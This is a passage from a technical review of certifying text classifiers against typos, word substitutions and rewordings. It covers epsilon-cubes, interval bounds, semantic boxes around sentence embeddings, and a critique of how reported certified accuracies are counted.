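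*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) measured the problem for whole sentences. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 edits that changed the meaning, and a panel of three language models checked the results. Every meaning-changing edit lay farther from the original question than every rewording for 30% of the questions with one sentence embedding and 20% with another. For the rest, any ℓ₂ ball centred on the question that contains all the rewordings also contains at least one meaning-changing edit.

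Length seems to explain much of this. Adding "not" to a short question changes one word, while a thorough rewording may change nearly all of them, and the embeddings depend strongly on wording. The type of edit also mattered. With the better embedding, swapping one named person or thing for another moved the vector farther than any synonym replacement in 91% of questions, but changing a single attribute, such as a date, moved it farther than the freest rewordings in only 45%. On 64 paragraphs of around 110 tokens (words or pieces of words), the separation was complete in 100% and 98% of cases.

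Questions to a chatbot are short, so the lower figures apply here. But they probably overstate the danger for this classifier, because a change of meaning doesn't always change the label. For example, "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about being a chatbot.

### Volume in 30 dimensions

An ε-cube in m dimensions has sides of length 2ε and volume (2ε)ᵐ. The chatbot classifier has m = 30, which gives:

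| ε | Side | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰ |

Making ε ten times smaller divides the volume by 10³⁰, a factor of ten for each of the 30 coordinates. Reducing ε by just 10% removes about 96% of the volume, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. The effect grows with the dimension. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same formula to cubes in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2, an early language model, where increasing the radius by 10% multiplies the volume by about 6 × 10³¹.

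Sentences drop out of a shrinking cube for a related reason. A sentence is inside only if all 30 of its coordinates are within ε of the centre. Suppose each coordinate of an altered sentence independently had a 95% chance of being within ε. All 30 would then be within ε about 21% of the time. If a smaller ε lowered the chance for each coordinate to 60%, all 30 would be within ε only about 2 times in 10 million.

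Real coordinates don't vary independently, and shrinking the cubes reduces coverage much less than independence or the change in volume would suggest. Casadio and colleagues found that cubes with ε = 0.05 around the positive training sentences contained 38.47% of a large set of automatic alterations, mostly typos and small word changes, and that cubes with ε = 0.005 contained 1.95%. Coverage fell by a factor of about 20, while volume fell by a factor of 10³⁰.

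A region's volume is a poor guide to how many sentences it contains, because sentence embeddings are not spread evenly through the space. The 3,400 larger cubes together fill about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the box that encloses the whole training set, but they lie where the sentences are. Casadio and colleagues drew a single box around all the positive training sentences and shrank it until it contained no negative ones. The resulting box has more than 10¹⁶ times the combined volume of the cubes but contains 50.91% of the alterations, only 12 percentage points more than the cubes do. Shrinking the box can also exclude positive sentences, which is presumably part of the reason it doesn't contain more of the alterations.

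A region's volume also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If a developer multiplied every coordinate by 10 and enlarged the regions to match, each region would contain the same sentences as before but have 10³⁰ times the volume.

### What a certified radius promises

A certified radius is a value of ε for which a verifier has proved that the label stays the same throughout the ball. The maximal safe radius is the distance from a text to the nearest point where the label changes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) computes lower and upper bounds. Linear relaxation gives the lower bound, which is the certified radius, and a search for word replacements that change the label gives the upper bound. In the paper's illustration, "odd" lies inside the certified radius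 around "strange" and is a safe replacement, while "timeless" lies between the two bounds and remains undecided.

Suppose a verifier certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 around the embedding of "Are you a robot?" Any text whose embedding is within 0.05 of the original in every coordinate gets the same label, even if nobody has thought of that text. A given text is easy to check by embedding it and comparing its 30 coordinates with the original's.

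The certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular rewording lies inside the ball, or that the label is correct for a text that does. The label also doesn't necessarily change outside the ball, because the true safe radius may be larger than the certified one.

For word vectors, we also need to know which words may change. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues hold every word fixed except a chosen few. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) lets every word vector in the text move by up to ε at once, so a guarantee for the same ε is stronger.

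Thapliyal also compared certified radii with distances between actual words, using a small classifier of toxic comments. At a radius of 0.0001, the method certified 59% of correctly classified comments, but the average typo moves a word's vector farther than that. At 0.001, the ball includes only the closest synonyms, and the certified share drops to 26%. Thapliyal treats the comparison as a rough guide, not a guarantee about text, but it suggests that a method can certify a fairly high percentage of comments at a radius too small to include a typical misspelling.

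The same radius can cover different words in different embeddings. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes a training setting that compresses the embedding space. The verifiable radius shrinks with the space, but the distances between related words hardly change, so some of those words can fall outside the radius. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues account for scale by dividing the radius by the diameter of the embedding space.

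A radius measured on the text itself is easier to interpret. *CluCERT* (2025) measures its radius in changed words, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Every point of such a region is a text. But even here, a small distance doesn't guarantee the same meaning. "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a doctor?" differ by one word, so a certificate covering every one-word change to the first would guarantee a mistake on the second.

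### The case for distance regions

Distance regions remain common despite these problems. Casadio and colleagues list several studies of recurrent networks and transformers that use them. Distance regions are simple to reproduce because the embedding, a norm and a radius define the region around any input. A region built from synonyms or rewordings also depends on a word list or a language model, whose gaps and mistakes affect which inputs the region includes.

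Regions defined by distance can also cover changes that nobody thought to list. For some film reviews, La Malfa and colleagues certified a radius larger than the diameter of the embedding space. This proves that replacing any one word with any other word, related or not, leaves the label unchanged. This is sensible for a long review, because one word seldom decides whether the writer liked the film, but it would be a fault for a four-word question to a chatbot, where one word can change what is being asked.

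The main drawback of an ε-cube is that it must be equally wide in every direction. Suppose a rewording moves a sentence's vector by 0.2 in one coordinate and by 0.01 in each of the other 29. A cube centred on the original sentence needs ε = 0.2 to include the rewording, which gives it a volume of about 10⁻¹². A box with the same centre can include the rewording by extending 0.2 in the one coordinate and 0.01 in the others, and its volume is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰. Verifying the box requires proving much less, but constructing it requires knowing which way rewordings move the vector.

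## Regions built from lists of allowed word substitutions

These regions lie in the space of word vectors. A developer who has a list of allowed replacements for each word knows where a substitution can move the word's vector and can fit the box to those changes. If the list for "film" contains only "movie" and "picture", the box needs to extend only far enough to include the vectors for those two words.

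### A finite set too large to check

Let S(x, i) be the list of words allowed in position i of a text x, including the original word. Choosing one word independently from each list gives a variant of the text. A ten-word sentence with five choices per word has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 variants, and the classifier is robust on that sentence only if it labels all of them correctly.

A small network could process ten million sentences one by one, but the number of variants grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used IMDB, a standard dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The median review had 10³¹ variants, and the most for any review was 10²⁷¹.

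The lists are based on an earlier attack. Each word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. The classifier uses different vectors. At test time, a language model also removes replacements that make the text much less probable. The lists depend only on the original text, so a replacement cannot itself be replaced, which would let the meaning drift.

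### One box for each word

To apply interval bounds, Jia and colleagues enclose each word's candidates in the smallest box that contains all their vectors. If φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th coordinate of the vector for word w, the limits for the i-th word are

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, taken over all w in S(x, i).

The boxes for all the words together form one large box. It contains every variant of the text, along with infinitely many points that don't correspond to any text.

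A box around the word vectors can contain misclassified points even when the classifier gets every allowed word right. Suppose a text consists of the word "good", which can be replaced by "fine" or "nice", and the three words have vectors (0.6, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second. If the margin for "positive" is x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, the words have margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the classifier gets them all right. But the margin is −0.1 at the corner (0.4, 0.3), which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "good" and isn't the vector of any word.

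A proof over the box covers every listed sentence because each one is a point in the box. If the proof fails, the classifier may mislabel a listed sentence, it may go wrong only at points that aren't sentences, or the bounds may be too loose. A complete verifier rules out only the last possibility. If it supplies a counterexample, the developer can check whether it is a listed sentence by comparing the coordinates for each word with the vectors of the listed words. Even if it isn't, another point in the box may be a listed sentence with the wrong label.

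### Bounds through the model and into training

Interval bound propagation already had rules for weighted sums and ReLUs. Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that are common in language models:

- Multiplication. The extremes of a product are among the four products of the end points. If one factor lies in [−1, 2] and the other in [3, 4], the product lies in [−4, 8]. This rule is needed for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry a hidden state along.
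- Softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A word's weight is greatest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the other scores are at their lower limits. Attention layers use such weights to decide how much each word counts.

The same bounds serve in training, where the network minimises

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over the box).

Training starts with κ at 0 and each box shrunk to the original word's vector, then increases both gradually. Starting with full-sized boxes lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. The network also learns to transform the word vectors before the boxes are drawn, so training can move the vectors to keep their boxes small. Without this transformation, certified accuracy on the development set never exceeded 52.2%.

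The table shows results on 1,000 IMDB test reviews for a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of neighbouring words. The attack searches for a combination of listed replacements that changes the label.

| Training | Correct after attack | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random variants added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

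The share of these reviews for which the network labels every variant correctly lies between the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, that range is only 0.8 points wide. For the one trained on random variants, it runs from 0.3% to 35.2%, so the network's low certified accuracy is weak evidence of how it treats real sentences.

Making the model robust lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. An LSTM reached a certified accuracy of only 63.0%, perhaps because looseness in the bounds builds up over its many sequential steps.

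### A tighter shape for a few changes

In the same year, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead limited the number of changes, allowing at most k synonyms or typos per text. A typo here replaces a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. A box fits this set poorly because the box also includes texts in which every word has changed.

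Their alternative for k = 1 is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the original text and all the texts with one change. In the example with "good", "fine" and "nice", the hull is a triangle that excludes the corner of the box where the property failed. The smallest margin inside the triangle is 0.1, so the property holds there.

For larger k, the method stretches the shape away from the original text by a factor of k, which is enough to include texts with several changes. For example, let k = 2, let x₀ be the original text, and let s₁ and s₂ be the shifts caused by two separate changes. The text with both changes is x₀ + s₁ + s₂, which lies halfway between the stretched corners x₀ + 2s₁ and x₀ + 2s₂. Those corners overshoot the replacement words and generally don't correspond to texts, so the proof again covers more than it needs to.

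When k was small, Huang and colleagues could also check every variant, up to 1,436,026 for one sentence with three typos, and so measure how many failures an attack misses. They trained a network on attacks and tested it on single sentences from film reviews. It labelled 74.9% correctly after a standard attack, but only 25.8% when every variant had to be labelled correctly. The attack missed, for example, the typo "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times". A network trained with interval bounds scored 73.1% on both tests. With synonyms, which give far fewer variants, the two networks' exhaustive scores were much closer, at 74.6% and 76.5%.

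The placement of the word vectors affects how much can be proved. When Huang and colleagues switched to vectors that place synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart, the number of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds a related constraint to training that moves a word's substitutes closer together, which shrinks the box around them, and moves other words farther away so that the classifier can still distinguish them.

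Better word vectors don't stop intervals from becoming looser in deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that intervals became too loose to certify anything on BERT.

### Deleted words

In *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. They required that deleting words from the premise should never make the classifier more confident in its original answer. This differs from robustness in the usual sense because the label may change. The property is aimed at networks that reach the right answer without using most of the text. For a fifth of the test examples in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the researchers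 could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the network's confidence.

The network being verified uses attention, so deleting a word removes its weight and scales up the remaining weights to sum to 1 again. The verifier computes this effect exactly for each single deletion and takes the smallest and largest value of every coordinate. It then extends these limits to deletions of several words and passes them through the remaining layers as intervals. Training with interval bounds raised verified accuracy on SNLI to 18.36%, from 2.83% with ordinary training. On MNLI, it raised verified accuracy from 7.77% to 17.44% but cut ordinary accuracy from 60.00% to 44.95%.

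For texts of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could also check every possible deletion. The table gives the percentage of examples that were classified correctly and met the requirement.

| Training | Proved with intervals | True by exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.34% | 5.13% |
| On deletions found by a search | 5.13% | 31.90% |
| With interval bounds | 19.29% | 20.68% |

The interval method missed about five out of six true cases for the network trained on searched deletions. It also reversed the ranking of the two best networks. The network trained with interval bounds has a certified figure almost four times as high as the one trained on searched deletions, but it does worse on the actual texts. A low certified figure can therefore reflect a poor match between the network and the proof method.

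### Changes described by a program

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) describes a small language in which a developer can specify the allowed edits, including insertions and swaps as well as word replacements and deletions. Its method for enclosing the edited texts requires the first layer to be a weighted sum, which rules out recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

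*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) removed this restriction with a method called ARC. An LSTM's hidden state after a few words depends only on those words, so edited texts with the same opening words share their early states. ARC stores these states and reuses them instead of recomputing them for each text (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, 2023). It still encloses sets of states in boxes, so it has the same weakness as the earlier methods. Its performance degrades significantly beyond two substitutions, according to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025).

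### Growth bounds and their "certified" figures

Bouri and Saoud's own method limits how quickly a network's outputs can change. A growth bound matrix M has one entry for each pair of an output i and an input coordinate j. The entry is an upper limit on the size of the derivative of that output with respect to that input, anywhere in the allowed domain. If the input moves by δ, then

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

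This is a finer version of the Lipschitz constant, with a separate limit for each pair instead of one for the whole network. Training adds the sum of the entries to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive.

The inequality is sound, but F is only part of the classifier. It is the convolution and pooling layer in the CNN and a single cell in the LSTM. For the LSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last cell in each reading direction. A changed word in the middle of a review affects that cell through the hidden state, so a certificate would also have to bound the change in that state. It would then have to propagate the bound through the final layer and compare the result with the margin. Bouri and Saoud do not report how many reviews pass such a test.

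The reported "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB is an LSTM's accuracy on 1,000 sampled reviews after an attack called PSO. Another attack, PWWS, which draws its synonyms from a different dictionary, reduced the same LSTM to 76.8%. The method looks good as a practical defence. Under PSO, the CNN trained with growth bounds scored 84.3%, and one trained with interval bounds scored 75.9%. The growth-bound CNN was also more accurate on unaltered reviews, at 90.2% against 81.7%. However, only the interval method provides a proof for each review it certifies.

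Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. If Tᵢⱼₘ bounds the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and m, their inequality becomes

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₘ Tᵢⱼₘ |δⱼ| |δₘ|.

The paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness, but for any given network the new bound is at best equal to the old one, because the first term was already a valid bound and the second is never negative. A second-order term could tighten the bound if the first term used the actual derivative at x instead of its worst value over the domain. Penalising T during training may still produce a smoother network, but that needs experimental support.

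The results are hard to compare because the denominator changes. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, the paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a CNN that classifies only 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly. The 90.7% is again accuracy under the PSO attack, but counted only among questions that the network classified correctly before the attack. As a share of all questions, it is about 57%. The paper reports 67.3% for the 2025 method. If that figure counts all sampled questions, as the 2025 description suggests, the newer method did worse. The same conversion reverses the reported improvement for both networks, on both datasets and under all three attacks.

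| Method | IMDB figure for a CNN | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 74.2% | correct, with a proof for every listed variant |
| Bouri and Saoud | 84.3% | correct after the PSO attack |
| Bouri and colleagues | 92.3% | correct after the PSO attack, among those correct before it |

### Whether the lists preserve the label

A listed replacement can keep the label correct in one task but not in another. Replacing "good" with "best" in a film review leaves it positive, but the same replacement can change the answer in an inference task. The premise "The children show their good drawings to a teacher" entails the hypothesis "The children show their good drawings", but not "The children show their best drawings". If the list allowed this change to the hypothesis, a proof that the model's label stays "entailment" would show that the model mislabels the changed pair.

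Jia and colleagues used the same kind of list for reviews and for SNLI, where only the hypothesis could change. They cite human judgements that the earlier attack's examples kept their original labels. This is reasonable evidence for the lists, but people judged only examples the attack had produced, while a certificate covers every combination of allowed substitutions.

Small changes can also add up. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word, which would automatically make a classifier robust. But linking neighbour to neighbour put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their rule against replacing a word more than once prevents such chains, but several words in a text can still each shift slightly in meaning. In one of Bouri and Saoud's examples, an attack on a film review changed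 "incredible" to "astonishing", "masterful" to "proficient" and "stunning" to "striking", among other replacements. The classifier switched from 93% confidence in "positive" to 58% in "negative". The review still praises the film, though "proficient" is weaker praise than "masterful".

A stricter list reduces the risk of wrong labels but leaves out more of what people write. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume the attacker uses the defender's synonym list, which a real attacker has no reason to do. Even a longer list doesn't cover edits that change the number of words. *CERT-ED* (2024) notes that inserting a single word voids a certificate based on substitutions. For example, a proof covering every listed replacement in "Are you a robot?" would not cover "Are you really a robot?"

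## Regions built from rewordings of a whole sentence

With sentence embeddings, one region can contain both "Are you a robot?" and "Are you really a robot?" The developer can write the altered sentences and embed them, without having to predict how the extra word will move the vector. Casadio and colleagues enclose the resulting points in a box, which they call a semantic subspace.

### From a sentence to a box

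The construction has four steps:

1. Take a sentence s₀ of the class to be verified.
2. Generate b altered versions, s₁ to s_b, that are meant to keep its meaning.
3. Embed all b + 1 sentences.
4. In each coordinate, find the smallest and largest value among the embeddings.

The region is the smallest box that contains all the points:

H = {x : minᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ for every coordinate j}, where i runs from 0 to b.

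Jia and colleagues used the same formula for the substitutes of a single word. Here each point stands for a complete sentence.

Casadio and colleagues illustrate the construction with "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level alterations:

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete a word | Can u tell if you are a chatbot? |
| Repeat a word | Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot? |
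| Negate the verb | Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot? |
| Switch singular and plural | Can u tell me if you is a chatbot? |
| Change the word order | Can u tell me if you are chatbot a? |
| Change the tense | Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? |

The seven sentences become seven points with 30 coordinates each. The box needs only 60 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Repeating the procedure for all 3,400 positive training sentences gives 3,400 boxes.

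Unlike an ε-cube, this box leaves no margin around its sentences. Each of its 60 faces touches at least one of the seven sentences, so a sentence lies on eight or nine faces on average. If another typo moves a sentence's vector even slightly outwards through one of those faces, the new sentence is outside the box.

### Where the altered sentences come from

Casadio and colleagues generate typos and word changes with rules that Moradi and Samwald published to imitate ordinary typing errors. The character rules insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat one character, so "robot" can become "robt", "ronot" or "rboot". They apply only to words of at least three characters and never change the first or last character. The table lists the six word rules, which leave out synonyms because the sentence-level rewordings are supposed to supply them.

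Some rules don't suit every dataset. In the set of medical questions, negation would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee" and make the label unclear. Changing the tense is impossible for "peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help", which has no suitable verb. For these questions, the researchers kept only deletion, repetition and word order.

Two language models produce the sentence-level alterations. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 that other researchers trained on pairs of related sentences, and it lets the user control what kind of change is made and where. It generates counterfactuals, or "what if" variants, which don't necessarily keep the original meaning. Vicuna is an open chatbot model with 13 billion parameters, and it is prompted to rephrase a sentence five times. For "How long will I be contagious?" it can return "Will I be contagious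 for long?" but also "How many years will I be contagious?" The second is a stranger question, though both are still medical.

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python library that generates the alterations, embeds them, draws the boxes and trains the classifier. It then writes the network and the boxes in the standard file formats that competition verifiers read. Earlier work on word substitutions tied the region to a particular bounding and training algorithm. ANTONIO separates the region from the algorithm, so a developer can change the embedding or the verifier without changing anything else.

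The text boxes in the yearly competition come from this tool. According to Ladner and colleagues, each box encloses the typos, word changes and Vicuna rewordings of one positive sentence. The designers also trained the two competition networks against attacks that search inside such boxes.

### Convex hull, zonotope or box

A box is a crude way to enclose a set of points. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places four versions of a sentence at (0, 0), (1, 1.2), (1.2, 1) and (3, 3). The points lie close to a diagonal line, but the smallest upright box around them runs from 0 to 3 in both coordinates and has area 9. It contains the corner (3, 0), which is more than 2 units from the nearest of the four points. Their convex hull is a thin kite with area 0.6. A zonotope has to be symmetrical about its centre, so it can't match the kite exactly, but a six-sided one with area 0.76 contains all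 four points.

| Shape | Area in the example | Construction cost | Use as an input region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.6 | on the order of p^(m/2) | rejected as too costly |
| Zonotope | 0.76 | on the order of m × p | CORA, but not Marabou or α,β-CROWN |
| Box | 9 | on the order of m | all verifiers |

The computational complexities are from Casadio and colleagues, for m dimensions, where p is the number of points for a hull and the number of variables for a zonotope. For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, the hull formula gives 7¹⁵, or about 5 × 10¹². Faster methods that approximate the hull from the inside produced regions containing almost no sentence embeddings. The figure for the box covers only writing down its limits, and finding them also requires checking every coordinate of every point.

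Hulls may be more practical than this figure suggests, because it is for computing all the faces, which a verifier may not need. A weighted sum over a hull takes its smallest and largest values at the corners, so the seven points are enough to find exact limits for each unit's input in the first hidden layer. Huang and colleagues' hulls for word substitutions are practical for the same reason. A hull would also be much more precise than a box. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so in a 30-dimensional space their hull has no volume, while their box normally extends in all 30.

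Casadio and colleagues compared zonotopes with boxes, using the verifier CORA on regions built from Polyjuice's versions of the medical questions. CORA proved the property for 55.73% of the zonotopes and 29.10% of the boxes. α,β-CROWN, which accepts only boxes, proved it for 88.41% of them, so most of the boxes on which CORA failed were robust. The experiment shows that a tighter shape helps a verifier with loose bounds, but how much it would help a more precise verifier is still unknown.

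In principle, a developer could already use such a verifier on zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map plus a shift, where the cube has one dimension for each of the zonotope's variables. If the developer adds the map and shift to the front of the network as an extra layer, verifying the extended network on the cube is equivalent to verifying the original network on the zonotope.

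### Shrinking, clustering and rotating

A loose box is most of a problem when it encloses many sentences, because it may then include sentences of the other class. To reduce this risk, Casadio and colleagues use shrinking and clustering for boxes drawn around the whole positive class or large groups within it, and they rotate the data for every box.

Shrinking excludes each known unwanted sentence by moving one side of the box past it. In each coordinate, the algorithm finds the limit nearer to the unwanted sentence and counts how many wanted sentences the box would lose if that limit moved just past it. It then makes the move that loses the fewest. Suppose an unwanted sentence lies at (2.5, 1.1) in the example. Raising the lower limit of the second coordinate above 1.1 would lose (0, 0) and (1.2, 1). Lowering the upper limit of the first coordinate below 2.5 would lose only (3, 3), so the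 algorithm does that.

The limit of the box moves past the unwanted sentence by an amount δ, which Casadio and colleagues give as e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Double-precision arithmetic would round away a change that small for any coordinate of normal magnitude, leaving the unwanted sentence on the face of the box. An implementation therefore needs a larger δ or has to exclude the face.

Even with a suitable δ, the cut is as small as possible. This keeps the most wanted sentences but can leave close variants of the unwanted one inside. For example, a misspelt version at (2.4, 1.1) would still be in the box. If the classifier correctly labels it negative, the property is false and no sound verifier can prove it. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that large regions need a cleverer algorithm.

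Clustering divides the sentences into groups and draws a box around each. The method, k-means, assigns every point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. With k = 2, it separates (3, 3) from the other three points in the example. Their box has area 1.44 and excludes (2.5, 1.1) and (3, 0), and every wanted sentence is still inside a box. Clustering doesn't guarantee that every unwanted sentence falls outside the boxes, so the researchers combine it with shrinking.

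The volumes for the chatbot data fall quickly as the groups get smaller:

| What each box encloses | Number of boxes | Average volume |
|---|---|---|
| All positive sentences, after shrinking | 1 | 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One of 50 clusters | 50 | 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One of 250 clusters | 250 | 6.42 × 10⁻²² |
| One sentence and its word-level alterations | 3,400 | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The last figure is close to 10⁻³⁰, the volume of an ε-cube with ε = 0.05. Comparing the two kinds of region is therefore useful, since they differ much more in shape and position than in size.

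Rotating the data lines up their main directions of variation with the coordinate axes. Singular value decomposition finds these directions by factoring the matrix X, which has one row for each embedded sentence, as UΣV\*. The columns of V are the directions, and Σ measures how far the data extend along each. The rotated data are XV.

For the four points in the example, the two directions are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, with singular values of about 4.78 and 0.2. In the new coordinates, the points are (0, 0), (1.56, 0.14), (1.56, −0.14) and (4.24, 0). Their box measures 4.24 by 0.28 and has area 1.2, compared with 9 before. The empty corner (3, 0) moves to (2.12, −2.12), far outside the box. The negative sentence at (2.5, 1.1) is also outside, so the box does not need to shrink.

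The classifier is trained on the rotated vectors, so the verifier still receives an axis-aligned box and needs no changes. The vector for each new sentence must be rotated the same way before it reaches the classifier.

The benefit is less certain for real sentences than for these four points. Rotation doesn't always give the smallest box. The corners of a square centred on the origin vary equally in all directions, so the method may align the box with the diagonals, which doubles its area. ANTONIO also rotates the data before drawing boxes around single sentences, so the rotation suits the dataset as a whole, but the versions of one sentence may vary in different directions.

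ANTONIO reduces the embeddings from 384 numbers to 30 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. PCA already aligns the data with those directions, so a separate rotation computed from the same sentences adds nothing. A rotation computed from other data, such as the positive sentences alone, can make a difference. Casadio and colleagues call their rotation effective, but their comparison of shapes does not include unrotated boxes.

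### Boxes for other kinds of property

A box doesn't have to surround a known input. Flinkow and colleagues use boxes in a framework for training networks to satisfy properties of the form "if P(x), then Q(f(x))", where f is the network. P can be any combination of fixed limits on single coordinates. Joining two conditions with "and" gives the overlap of their boxes, and "or" gives the union. The 3,400 chatbot boxes could therefore together form the condition P of a single property.

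One example is a property of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system. P requires the other aircraft to be at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Q requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest of the five scores, which would make it the worst option in this network. The box defined by P covers every situation that meets these conditions and isn't built around any recorded flight. Its sides also have a physical meaning, which the coordinates of a sentence embedding generally lack.

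Fixed limits on each coordinate can't express a condition in which one coordinate depends on another. Flinkow and colleagues encountered this problem with a gliding drone that should follow the line y = −x. Whether the drone is above the line depends on x and y together, so no single box describes that condition. The four sentences have the same problem before rotation, because separate limits on the two coordinates can't include both (0, 0) and (3, 3) without also including (3, 0).

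### What is semantic about the region

Meaning affects which points are chosen, but the formula for the box uses only their smallest and largest coordinates in each dimension. It would enclose seven unrelated sentences in the same way. A box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and nearly all of them combine coordinates from different sentences. As with an ε-cube, almost no point inside the box is the embedding of a text.

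Casadio and colleagues also use the term "semantic" broadly. They count regions built from typos as semantic, and they treat the earlier boxes for word substitutions as first attempts at the same idea. A box around "robt", "ronot" and "rboot" shows how far the embedding moves when someone misspells a word. It might not contain "Am I speaking with a person?", which has the same purpose as the original question but shares almost none of its words.

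The name is justified in a narrower sense, because the box is wider in the directions where the alterations moved the vector more. Casadio and colleagues found that verifiers proved robustness for more of these boxes than for cubes of similar size.

### What the box inherits

A box depends first on the program that generated the alterations. For the medical questions, boxes built from Polyjuice's output have an average volume of 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸, about 260 times that of boxes built from typos. In 30 dimensions, that means sides only about 20% longer. The box contains every sentence the generator produces, including any whose meaning has changed, and the verifier cannot detect the change. A kind of rewording that the generator never produces falls inside the box only by chance.

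The number of alterations matters too, because each new one either leaves the box unchanged or enlarges it. As a rough estimate, suppose that the versions of a sentence were independent random draws and that the coordinates were independent of one another. A new version would then fall within a box built from n versions in any given coordinate with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). For n = 7, this is 75%, so the new version would fit in all 30 coordinates only about once in 5,600 times. With 16 alterations and the original, as in Casadio and colleagues' later experiments, the chance would be about 3%, and it would take 87 versions to reach 50%.

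Real alterations are far from independent, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show that a box built from a handful of rewordings can easily miss the next one. Adding more rewordings can make the box harder to verify, because a single odd one can stretch it along many dimensions, and the classifier has to give the right label throughout the added space.

Finally, the box depends on the embedding and on the reduction to 30 coordinates. The reduction discards 354 of the 384 directions, so differences between sentences in those directions do not affect the classifier's output. In the original space, the region therefore extends without limit along all of them. Two sentences that Sentence-BERT places far apart can fall in the same box if they differ mainly in the directions PCA removed.

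Casadio and colleagues also tried two larger embedding models based on GPT, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 22 million for the Sentence-BERT model. The boxes had between 10⁵² and 10⁵⁵ times the volume of the Sentence-BERT boxes, which the researchers connect with the lower share of boxes they could verify. But in 30 dimensions, such a factor means sides roughly 54 to 68 times as long, and some or all of that difference could come simply from larger coordinate values in the GPT-based embeddings.

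## How many regions are proved, and how much language they cover

A box around a sentence and its rewordings is useful to a chatbot's designer only if a verifier can prove the property over the box and new questions fall inside it. Shrinking the box makes the property easier to prove but leaves out more sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured how many regions could be verified and how many new sentences fell inside them, for cubes and boxes on two datasets.

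### Two percentages

Let S₁, …, Sₗ be the regions, and let cᵢ be the class that every point of Sᵢ should receive. Write V(N, Sᵢ, cᵢ) = 1 if the verifier proves this for the network N, and 0 if it finds a counterexample or gives no answer. Verifiability is the average of these values:

W = (1/l) Σᵢ V(N, Sᵢ, cᵢ).

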